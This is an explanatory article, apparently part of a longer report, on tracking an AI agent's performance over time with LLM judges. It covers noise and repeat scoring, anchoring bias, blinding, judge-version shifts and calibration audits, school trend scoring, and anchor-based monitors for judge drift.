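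Averaging a judge's repeated scores of the same output reduces only the errors that vary between repeats. Correcting a systematic error, which recurs every time, requires outside evidence such as human labels.

### Whether to score more outputs or repeat the scores

A trend depends on the average of a batch, and for an average the number of outputs matters more than the number of repeats. Suppose a developer draws *n* independent outputs at random and scores each one *m* times. Each score consists of the output's long-run average plus the noise of that repeat. The batch mean averages over *n* outputs and over *n* × *m* repeats, so its variance is

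between-output variance/*n* + within-output variance/(*n* × *m*)

Extra repeats reduce only the second term. Taking Yagubyan's shares of 0.553 and 0.447, and setting the variance of a single score to 1, a budget of 1,000 scores gives these results:

- 200 outputs scored five times each: 0.553/200 + 0.447/1,000 = 0.0032
- 1,000 outputs scored once each: 0.553/1,000 + 0.447/1,000 = 0.0010

For the same number of scores, the second plan has less than a third of the first plan's variance. On Yagubyan's ten-point scale, the standard error falls from about 0.05 to 0.03 points. Scoring the 200 outputs an unlimited number of times would reduce the variance only to 0.0028, and scoring 362 outputs once each would give a slightly lower variance than that.

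These shares overstate how much the judge's scores vary, and repeat scoring is even less useful when the judge is more consistent. With an ICC of 0.977, scoring each of 200 outputs five times instead of once would reduce the variance by less than 2%.

Repeats are worthwhile if outputs are scarce or expensive. If only 200 outputs survive from a period, scoring each one twice with Yagubyan's shares lowers the variance from 0.0050 to 0.0039. In a replay, the developer must also pay to generate each output. The number of repeats that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget is

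*m* = √[(cost of obtaining an output / cost of one score) × (within-output variance / between-output variance)]

With the same shares, an output is worth scoring about three times if generating it costs ten times as much as scoring it. A stored output costs almost nothing to obtain, so one score is usually enough. Developers also need repeated scores when they act on individual outputs, for example when deciding which transcripts to send to a human reviewer.

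The formula covers only errors that are independent from one output to the next. If a judge scores everything half a point too high, neither more outputs nor more repeats will correct the error. At temperature 0 the within-output term may be close to zero, but any error tied to the wording of an output then becomes part of the between-output term. Scoring more outputs reduces this error if it averages out across the batch, but scoring the same output repeatedly doesn't.

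Judges are also inconsistent when they choose between an old and a new output. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant across all the questions. The judges still usually named a winner when asked to choose, but on 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of a judge's verdicts went against its own majority verdict.

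### Why the worst outputs seem to improve

Developers often re-score the outputs that did worst the first time. Those outputs will tend to score higher the second time even if nothing has changed, an effect known as regression to the mean. An output gets a low score partly because the judge generally rates it as weak and partly because that particular score happened to be harsh. When the judge scores it again, the new score will on average be closer to the judge's usual rating for that output, which is higher than the harsh first score.

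If the judge has not changed, the expected size of the effect is simple to calculate:

expected distance from the average on re-scoring = reliability × distance from the average on the first score

Suppose the average score is 8, the reliability is 0.55, and a developer selects outputs that scored 6, two points below the average. Their re-scores should be about 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 points below the average, or 6.9. The apparent improvement of 0.9 points comes entirely from how the outputs were selected. The scores of outputs selected for being unusually high would fall in the same way. The formula assumes a straight-line relation between first and second scores, so it is only approximate near the top or bottom of a scale.

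If a new judge version re-scores only the outputs that the old version scored lowest last spring, it may look more lenient even when the two are equally strict. If a new agent repeats only the tasks that the old one failed, it may look better even when it is no more capable. The effect is larger for the agent because some of the original failures came from chance variation in the old agent's answers as well as in the judge's scores.

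Choosing outputs at random avoids the problem. If the developer wants to study bad outputs, it can use the first score to select them and then discard that score. In the example, the developer would have the old judge score the selected outputs again, which should give an average of about 6.9. It would then compare this with the new judge's average. This requires access to the old judge version. To compare a new agent with the old one, the developer would run both agents again on the selected tasks.

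### Earlier scores left in the judge's prompt

The information around an output can also shift its score. An archive often holds the earlier score of each output next to its text, and a script that passes the whole record to the judge will reveal that score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how much this matters. They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight other models then scored these fixed answers from 0 to 5 under three conditions. The judge saw either

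- the task, the answer and the rubric only;
- the same, with a note that the answer was a revision; or
- the same, with the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4, so they carried no information about the answers. The prompt presented them as real scores, with no indication that they were random. Each judge scored each answer 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 attempts.

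Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect. The share of scores at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1. Averaged across the judges, the drop was 0.05 points for code review and between 0.28 and 0.34 for the other types of task. Changing the temperature made little difference.

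The earlier score may not explain the whole drop, because the third condition also added the attempt number. In a closer look at one creative-writing answer, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with all three items. The average was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation answer, however, GPT-4.1's new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The experiment did not include high earlier scores, so it does not show whether they would raise the new score.

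Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the judge to ignore the extra information. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it. Asking the judge to reason through each criterion separately increased the drop to 0.63. The instruction worked better on 219 real cases from a company's system for checking marketing messages. Without it, adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. Because the instruction helped in only one of the two settings, removing the information is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

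A re-score is meant to be a new measurement, and it can't independently check an earlier score that has influenced it, even if the earlier score is useful evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention that seeing previous ratings can help human raters apply a scale consistently when individual ratings are noisy. In a comparison over time, however, the bias may also affect only one set of outputs. If the March outputs carry low live scores and the September outputs have not been scored before, a judge like GPT-4.1 could mark the March outputs down and make the agent seem to have improved.

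### Hiding when and by what an output was produced

A judge that sees an output's date or model name might also score it differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test labels such as "old" and "new", so the case for hiding dates is weaker than the case for hiding scores. They cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement dropped from 95% to 15% when identical text carried different source names. Hiding dates takes little effort, and a judge that favoured newer systems could create a false trend of improvement.

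Blinding means removing such cues before the judge sees an output. The developer should delete earlier scores, reviewers' comments and previous judges' flags, and replace model and version names with one neutral label, including in the system prompt and the agent's own replies. This may not stop a judge from favouring its own family of models, as a Claude judge did in GAUGE, because an answer's style can still reveal its origin.

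Dates are harder to remove because they can determine whether an answer is right. A judge can't check whether an agent booked the correct flight without the travel dates. The developer can shift all the dates in a record by the same whole number of weeks, which preserves the order of events, the intervals between them and the days of the week. This won't work if the answer depends on public holidays or the news, and the developer may have to leave those dates in.

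The developer should shuffle the outputs from all periods before scoring. If the judge scores the March outputs on Monday and the September outputs on Tuesday, an unannounced change to the judge on Monday night will look like a change in the agent. After shuffling, such a change affects both periods about equally. The developer should also score each output in a fresh conversation with the judge, since earlier outputs and their scores could otherwise influence later scores.

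A developer can test whether dates affect a particular judge's scores. The judge scores the same few hundred outputs twice, labelled "March" in one run and "September" in the other, and the developer compares the averages. Any difference beyond the usual variation between repeat runs comes from the label.

### Measures that need no judge

Ordinary software can check some properties of an output. It can run an agent's code against tests, look up whether a booking exists in the database, or count tool calls, error messages and words. Given the same record and rule, it returns the same result every time, so the within-output variance is zero and there is no judge version to hold fixed.

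An exact measure can still be a poor one. LeetCode, for example, rejected working programs because of formatting marks. Counts are also ambiguous, since an agent that makes fewer tool calls may have become more efficient or started skipping steps. Exact measures are most useful as a check on the judge. If the judge's scores rise while test results and error counts stay the same, the developer should look at what changed in the outputs before announcing an improvement.

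Bodhwani and colleagues tested a very simple check, the "completion bit", which records only whether a conversation reached a normal end. Across 12 versions of one agent, some weakened by tight limits on reply length or the number of steps, the completion bit had a correlation of 0.87 with real success at the tasks, slightly higher than the judge's 0.80. In a broader comparison of 25 agents from six providers, its correlation fell to 0.51, while the judge's was 0.94. Of the 1,485 failures in that comparison, 96.5% were conversations that ended normally without solving the customer's problem. The completion bit is therefore good at detecting conversations that break off, but it misses most other failures.

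*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index combines 12 measures, including which tools the agents choose, the order and settings of their calls, how much the length of their replies varies, and how often people have to step in. Most need no judge, although one uses another model to compare the meaning of outputs. The index compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions and signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions.

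The evidence for the index comes from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows. Task success, for example, was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they do not show that deployed agents deteriorate this way or that the index would detect it if they did. The individual counts are still easy to compute from an archive. A developer can learn more by plotting them separately, because in a combined index a rise in one component can hide a fall in another.

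## What happens when the judge model is replaced

A company that follows an agent for several years will probably have to change its judge, because vendors retire their models. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027. Its retirement page says generally available models get at least six months' notice, but users of these models got three. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. Both judges whose noise Yagubyan measured are on OpenAI's list. After the shutdown nobody will be able to repeat the experiment through the standard service, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated access to a retired model.

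Developers also replace judges by choice, either by switching to a stronger or cheaper model or by editing the scoring prompt after finding a flaw in the rubric. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to detect judge changes as they happen, whether they come from edited prompts or unannounced model updates. A company can undo an edit if it kept the old wording, but it can't bring back a retired model. It still has last year's scores, but it can't find out how the old judge would have scored this month's outputs. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that losing a judge model can make earlier findings impossible to reproduce.

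### Three replacements under controlled conditions

Developers often expect a newer judge to be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this expectation on three pairs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The pairs were Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The researchers preregistered the study by recording their prompts, code and planned analysis before each stage's judges produced any scores.

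The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences between 2022 and 2026. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and confirmed particular weaknesses. Forty-eight proposals were anchors, a fixed set that every judge version scores: 12 were clean, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary. The other 300 formed the pool, used to check whether the anchor results held more widely. The main pool comparison used 220 of these for Qwen and Gemma, and all 300 for Mistral.

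A newer model might score a proposal differently simply because it knows more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores together. The researchers therefore repeated the scoring with different additions to the rubric:

- a packet of about six plain facts about the proposal, which a model from another family had extracted;
- a placebo packet of general facts about the research area, which said nothing about the proposal itself;
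- a "certificate" listing some of the proposal's weaknesses, based on the reviewers' findings; or
- a placebo certificate that belonged to a different proposal.

The placebos were necessary because any extra text might move a score, whatever it says. The Mistral pair did not receive the fact packets.

The next table gives the results with the rubric alone. Shifts are in standard deviations of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The last column shows what share of the best-scoring 30% of the pool changed when the judge did.

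| Judge pair | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank agreement between versions | Agreement of each version with itself (old, new) | Top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 | 39% |
| Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 | 59% |

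The new Qwen was clearly more lenient. Gemma's shift towards strictness is uncertain, because the confidence interval on the pool runs from −0.03 to +0.26 and the anchor result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Newer judges are therefore not always stricter, though three pairs can't show which direction is more common.

The new version of Mistral had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, which matters more than its average shift. It gave 93% of its pool scores the same value. All its replies were in the required format, and its written reasons differed from one proposal to the next. When asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones, which the old version had not done. The fault was in how it turned an assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly fixed this, raising the standard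 deviation of its anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points. The old version's was about 0.9 under either wording.

Part of the turnover is noise, since rescoring the pool with the same Qwen version replaced 24% to 29% of its top 30%. Mistral's 59% turnover is also uncertain. The new Mistral version gave equal scores to the two proposals in 86% of pairs, so its top 30% depends largely on how the analyst breaks ties. A later analysis in the same paper gives a turnover of 34% to 52% for the three model pairs, and its figures imply that Mistral was at the bottom of that range.

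### How a judge's scale can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge version as a function that turns an output *x* into a score:

score(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of assessments of the output, one for each criterion, such as accuracy or courtesy. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, and *b* raises or lowers every weighted total by the same amount. The function *g* converts the total into a score, and higher totals get higher scores. A new version of the judge can differ in its origin (*b*), in how it ranks outputs (*w*), or in its resolution, which is how sharply *g* separates good outputs from bad ones.

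In the following invented example, the old judge scores each of five customer-service answers by averaging its marks for accuracy and courtesy. The last three columns show how different new judges might score the same answers.

| Answer | Accuracy | Courtesy | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
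| C | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Mean** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

If only the origin has moved, the company can add one point to each old score to get the exact new score, and continue its series. In the "order changed" column, the new judge gives accuracy three times the weight of courtesy. The old judge gave answers A and B a 6 each, but the new judge gives A 7.5 and B 5. No formula can convert the old scores to the new ones, because it would have to turn 6 into both 7.5 and 5. In the last column, a formula exists but is useless because it converts every old score to 7.

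The means don't reliably show what changed. The mean rises by one point both when the origin moves and when the judge stops distinguishing between answers, and it stays the same when the order changes. Yet a change in weights can greatly affect a trend. Suppose an agent used to give answers like B and now gives answers like A. The old judge would show no change, while the new one would show an improvement of 2.5 points. Both judges apply their weights correctly, and their results differ because the weights differ.

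The researchers classify the difference between the two Qwen versions as mainly a change of origin, the Gemma difference as a change of order and the Mistral difference as a loss of resolution. These labels are approximate. In all three pairs, the two versions agreed with each other on the ranking less than either agreed with itself, so Qwen's order had changed somewhat too.

### What shared facts and conversion formulas could repair

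Giving both versions of a judge the same facts hardly narrowed the gap between them. Across 128 proposals scored by the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the fact packets reduced the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. The placebo packets reduced it by 0.17 for Qwen and 0.11 for Gemma, which suggests that any small benefit came from adding text in that format. However, the real facts touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a well-informed expert's notes might achieve.

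The certificates covered more of the weaknesses, about 29%. In an exploratory analysis of the Qwen and Gemma pairs, they narrowed the gap by 0.21 more than the placebo certificates did. A preregistered repeat with Mistral showed no such benefit, but it used only 33 proposals and its interval (−0.49 to +0.33) was too wide to rule one out.

The researchers also tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight-line formula. They fitted it on 24 anchors and required it to remove at least two thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It missed that target for both Qwen and Gemma. Qwen's gap reversed direction and grew slightly, from 0.18 to 0.20, and Gemma's grew from 0.06 to 0.74. The old Gemma had given all its anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to estimate a slope.

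Fitting the formula on proposals drawn at random from the pool worked better for Qwen. With 80 proposals, it typically removed about 81% of the average gap. For Gemma it removed about 25%, and it missed the two-thirds target in 77% of the random draws. A developer who wants to convert old scores should therefore fit the formula on a random sample of the archive instead of a hand-picked set, and test it on outputs outside the sample.

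Even a formula fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation in the gap across proposals. Zhang and Yang see this as evidence that judges had reordered the proposals, which is convincing for Gemma but less so for Qwen. When they measured each proposal's gap twice, the two measurements correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen, so most of Qwen's variation was random noise that no formula could have removed.

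The gap between Gemma's old and new versions also depended on the quality of the proposal. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. This pattern is particularly harmful when measuring a trend, because if an agent's outputs improved from weak to strong, a correction estimated on the early outputs would be wrong by about 1.2 standard deviations for the late ones. That error is more than twice the improvement of 0.48 that Zhang and Esposito found in the interviewing agent.

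Some of these changes reflect different assessments of the proposals. The researchers had another model compare the reasons that the old and new versions gave. Among proposals whose score changed by at least one point, the new version gave substantially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, but in only 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, it cited different defects. No person checked the comparisons, so the percentages are rough, but they are another reason to doubt that a formula could convert one judge's scores into another's.

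### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls that a developer can run before relying on a new judge. The old and new versions score the same anchors several times, and the developer then makes these checks in order:

| Check | Result that raises the alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the new scores have one value, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
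| Order | The versions' rankings agree less with each other than each does with itself | Re-score the outputs, or keep the old judge |
| Origin | The versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions to accept or reject | Calibrate, which means converting the old scores |

The researchers set these thresholds by convention and wrote them down only after seeing much of their data, so the rule's success on the original three pairs is weak evidence that it works. They then froze two of the checks, resolution and origin, and applied them to two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and the versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions at a cut-off score of 6. DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model, with 16.7% disagreement. Both new judges still distinguished clean anchors from flawed ones, so the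 rule recommended calibration in both cases.

When the researchers scored 220 pool proposals with the GPT pair, the shift was larger than on the anchors (0.73), and the two versions disagreed on 33% of decisions. Calibration helped, but they still disagreed on 19%.

The order check might have given a better warning. The two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors agreed at 0.85, lower than each version's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92). Under the full rule, a developer should have re-scored the outputs or kept the old judge, but the frozen rule recommended calibration. The tests therefore support the check for a collapsed scale better than they support the choice between calibrating and re-scoring.

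About 24 anchors are enough for a healthy judge if they come from the developer's own kind of work and deliberately include both clean and flawed outputs. When the Mistral pair reviewed 48 pieces of code, the new version was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient but did not collapse. Its most common value made up only 31% of its scores, and it separated correct from buggy code nearly as well as its predecessor.

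A developer tracking a trend may have no accept-or-reject threshold, and so need a substitute for the 10% rule. A sensible one is to have both judges score random outputs from an early batch and a late batch, then compare the gap between the judges' scores in the two batches. A single correction will preserve the trend if the gap is the same in both, but if the gap differs by half a point, the correction will distort the trend by that amount.

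### What an accuracy test can miss

Zhang and Yang cite the audit by Yang and colleagues as the closest earlier work. Yang and colleagues tested whether replacing a judge made the verdicts more accurate, using as judges four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The judges were tested on four sets of examples with known labels. In three sets they chose the better of two answers, and in the fourth they gave one of three grades.

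The only reliable gain came from moving from the smallest Qwen to the next size, which raised accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading examples from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the MiniMax updates made a statistically significant difference. On another set, the largest Qwen was right 76.9% of the time, slightly less often than the smallest, at 77.9%. No judge was best on all four sets. These results, like Mistral's different results on proposals and code, are a reason to test a replacement judge on the task it will score.

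However, two judges with the same accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable. If each chooses the wrong answer in 15% of pairs but they err on different pairs, they disagree on 30% of pairs. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how scores move on a numerical scale, so their method could miss a judge that still reasons well but gives nearly every output the same number, as the new Mistral did. Their audit does check for biases that the 200-call test leaves out, though. For example, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

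Their audit also shows how the software around a judge can affect its verdicts. In an experiment where two judges debated before deciding, the program recorded answer A as the winner whenever it could not read a judge's first reply. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points during the debates, but the researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from unreadable first replies. A company replacing its judge should keep each judge's raw replies and count how many its software failed to read.

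### Keeping one judge or re-scoring with each new one

A company can avoid replacing its judge for years by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the weights, prompt and settings the same. It can then score new outputs on the same scale as old ones. It needs to choose a good judge at the start, because the judge's faults will remain too. Mistral 3.1 would have been a bad choice, because its own scores agreed so poorly with each other.

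Keeping the same judge threatens validity mainly because its errors may change as the agent improves. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models to pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult maths problem. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate when they assessed answers from newer, stronger ones. Retraining on newer answers improved their accuracy, and judges trained on newer answers still assessed older ones fairly well. These judges were trained for the task, so the results may not hold for a general model working from a prompt. Still, an old judge may miss a strong agent's subtler mistakes and so overstate its progress. Dietz and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which an outdated judge fails to recognise a real advance.

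Years of use also give developers time to adapt the agent to what one judge scores highly. In an extreme case, Dietz and colleagues reordered the results of 60 search systems using the same model that would judge them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when humans assessed them. Milder exposure may do little harm. Zhang and Yang had a model revise proposals over six rounds using a judge's feedback, and compared the results with general revisions. Another judge rated both about equally, with a difference of 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.17 to +0.30).

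The company can instead re-score the whole archive whenever a better judge appears. This puts all periods on one scale without a conversion formula, and the company benefits from improvements in judging. The new Gemma agreed with human reviewers about soundness much better than the old one did, even though the change disrupted the ranking. Re-scoring short outputs costs little. Li reports $0.00156 per call for a strong judge reading about 600 tokens, so scoring 100,000 such outputs would cost $156. Long agent transcripts would cost far more.

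Re-scoring creates its own validity problem, because each new judge can change the scores of past outputs. A trend the company published last year may shrink or reverse under this year's judge, as in the example of answers A and B. A newer judge's training data may also include information that it shouldn't use in scoring. The new Qwen recognised 29% of the proposals it was tested on, compared with 12% for the old one. Similarly, a judge might mark down advice that was right at the time because its training data covers what happened later. The new judge may also favour outputs from its own model family.

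It seems better to score a series meant to last several years with a frozen judge and regularly check the results with a newer one, which only needs to score a random sample from each period. If both judges show the same trend, the result depends less on either one's standards. If they disagree, people should read some of the outputs on which the judges differ most before the company reports a change. A company whose judge runs on a vendor's servers should start the comparison as soon as it receives a retirement notice, while it can still run both judges on the same outputs.

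## Using fixed anchor outputs to tell a changed judge from a changed agent

A company can compare the old and new judges side by side only if it knows about the change in advance. If a vendor changes the judge model without notice, the old version may be gone before anyone notices. The company can still detect the change with an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs stored with the original judge's scores, by having the current judge rescore them at intervals. Changes in the agent can't affect these outputs, so any shift in their average score beyond noise must come from the judge.

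### Trend scoring in school assessments

Large school assessments have the same problem with human raters. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils in the United States, and the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in many countries every four years. Both repeat some questions from one round to the next. Some questions require written answers, and if the new raters are stricter than the previous ones, pupils will seem to have got worse.

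Both programmes therefore use trend scoring, in which the current raters score a sample of answers from an earlier round. NAEP's scoring system shows them a pool of answers that earlier raters have already scored. In 2020, for example, raters scored nine-year-olds' answers from a 2012 reading test. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, published the results for each question in *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

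*Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for the 2023 round. For each repeated question, raters in each country scored 200 answers that pupils there had given in the previous round. Everyone who scored the repeated questions had to take part, and software divided the old answers among them. They did this during the main scoring, so the check covered the same raters and the same period as the new scores. The scoring guides for repeated questions stayed the same, because a new guide could change the scores even if the raters were as strict as before.

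New raters usually agree closely with earlier ones. *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*, from the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center, reports that raters in the 2019 round gave fourth-grade mathematics answers the same score as their predecessors in 97% of cases, on international average. How much agreement to expect depends on how hard the answers are to score. NCES expects nearly complete agreement on a simple mathematics question but accepts 60% on an essay with a six-point scale. It therefore compares agreement across years with the agreement between two raters in the earlier year, and allows a gap of 8% for questions with two or three score levels and 10% for those with four to six.

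Agreement rates do not show whether the new raters are stricter or more lenient. NCES's *t statistics* describes a test that does, based on the difference between each answer's new and old scores. The scoring supervisor divides the average difference by its standard error, and raters stop work if the result is above 1.5 or below −1.5. The supervisor and a trainer then decide what to do, and usually discuss sample answers with the raters or retrain them. NCES accepts that the test will wrongly flag about 15% of comparisons when many answers are involved, which is tolerable when a false alarm leads only to a discussion.

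A company cannot retrain a vendor's model in this way. It can edit the judge's prompt, which creates another judge version, or it can estimate how far the scale has moved and correct for it.

### Subtracting the judge's shift

Suppose an agent's average live score has fallen by 0.1 points since the last quarter. The company has 200 anchors, and the current judge scores them 0.3 points lower on average than the original judge did. If the judge has become stricter by the same amount on every output, then

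change in the agent's outputs = change in live scores − change in anchor scores = −0.1 − (−0.3) = +0.2

The outputs have improved by 0.2 points, but the stricter judge hid the improvement. The 0.2 points may reflect a change in the mix of questions as well as in the agent's behaviour, because anchors can't show whether customers have started asking easier questions.

To find the uncertainty in the judge's shift, the company calculates the difference between each anchor's old and new scores. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, their average has a standard error of 0.8/√200, or 0.057, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about −0.41 to −0.19. Scoring the same outputs twice is much more precise than comparing two separate sets of 200, because one set might contain better outputs. If scores vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 1.5, comparing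 separate sets would give a standard error of 0.15.

The estimated improvement of 0.2 is less certain than the judge's shift, because the live averages are noisy too. With 400 outputs in each quarter and a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between the two live averages has a standard error of 0.106. Including the uncertainty from the anchors, the improvement has a standard error of √(0.106² + 0.057²), or 0.12, so it could still be due to chance. Increasing the anchor set to 800 would reduce this only to 0.11. At that point the company would gain more from grading more live outputs each quarter.

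### How the subtraction can go wrong

The calculation assumes that the judge's shift on the anchors equals its shift on the new outputs. Suppose the new judge scores short answers 0.5 points lower than the old one and long answers 0.1 points lower. If half of the anchors are short, their average falls by 0.3. But if the agent now writes long answers 90% of the time, the change of judge lowers the average on its current outputs by only 0.14, and the correct estimate of its improvement is 0.04 instead of 0.2.

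If the company knows that the shift depends on length, it can estimate the shift separately for short and long anchors and weight the results by the current shares of short and long outputs. The weighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the long anchors. With 100 anchors of each kind and the same spread as before, its standard error rises from 0.057 to 0.072.

Human raters also shift unevenly. Measurement Incorporated, a scoring company, describes its own research in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. Essay raters became slightly stricter over time on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, and the estimated effect on pupils' final scores was less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points. Judge models can shift far more unevenly, as Zhang and Yang found with the two versions of Gemma, and a company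 can't count on such shifts cancelling out.

Selecting anchors by their old scores can also create a false shift. If a company picks equal numbers of bad, middling and good outputs from a mostly good archive, even an unchanged judge will tend to score the bad ones higher the second time, because of regression to the mean. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) that this kind of selection can make both agreement rates and *t* statistics misleading. Donoghue and Sgammato give examples in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (2025) in which the choice of answers alone determines whether raters appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged. They note that the same problem arises when one automated scoring program replaces another.

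Their solution requires a second score from the original period. For all the answers that first received a particular score, the analyst compares the original raters' second scores with the new raters' scores. For example, suppose the old judge gave a group of anchors a 4 the first time and an average of 5.1 the second time. If the new judge gives them an average of 5.0, it is slightly stricter on this group. Comparing its scores with the first scores would have made it look a full point more lenient. The analyst repeats this for each original score and combines the results, giving more weight to common scores. In simulations, Donoghue and Sgammato found that tests of this kind detected real shifts well and raised slightly fewer false alarms than intended. A company can use the method only if the old judge scored its anchors twice, so it needs to collect the second scores while that judge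 is still available.

If a vendor changes the judge halfway through a quarter, only half of that quarter's outputs receive the stricter scores. In the first example, the judge change would then lower the live average by 0.15 points, and the agent's improvement would be 0.05 instead of 0.2. Scoring anchors throughout the quarter can show when the judge changed.

Anchors can also leak into training data. A later judge trained on the anchors and their human ratings may reproduce those ratings closely while scoring unfamiliar outputs quite differently. The anchor scores would then be unreliable evidence of how the judge's scoring of other outputs has changed. A milder version of this problem occurs when a company edits the judge's prompt until the anchor scores look right, because the anchors are then no longer an independent check. It is safer to keep the anchors private and to hold some out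 when adjusting prompts.

### A monitor that scores anchors continuously

Li's method for detecting judge changes uses anchors to determine whether a fall in scores comes from the agent or the judge. It runs two statistical tests side by side as outputs arrive.

The main test checks whether the agent's outputs have got worse. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%. Prediction-powered estimation then uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's errors. The test raises an alarm if the average score for any combination of topic and quality (such as the helpfulness of creative writing) has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li treats each combination separately because a decline confined to one topic can disappear in an overall average. In one experiment, a test on the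 overall averages never detected a mild decline of this kind.

The second test follows the strong judge. Li sets aside 200 anchors with human ratings. After every fifth output, the strong judge scores one anchor chosen at random, and the test records the gap between that score and the human rating. The gap is rescaled as follows:

gap = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the human raters agree, and a lower value means the judge is stricter. Before monitoring starts, Li calculates the baseline, which is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors.

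The test then works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each anchor. For a bet that the judge has become stricter, the rule is

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (baseline gap − observed gap)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, λ is 1, and human raters scored an anchor at 0.75. If the judge scores it at 0.5, the gap is 0.375 and the wealth grows by 12.5%. If the judge scores it at 1, the gap is 0.625 and the wealth shrinks by 12.5%. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, whatever the size of the bets. If the judge has become stricter, the wealth tends to grow.

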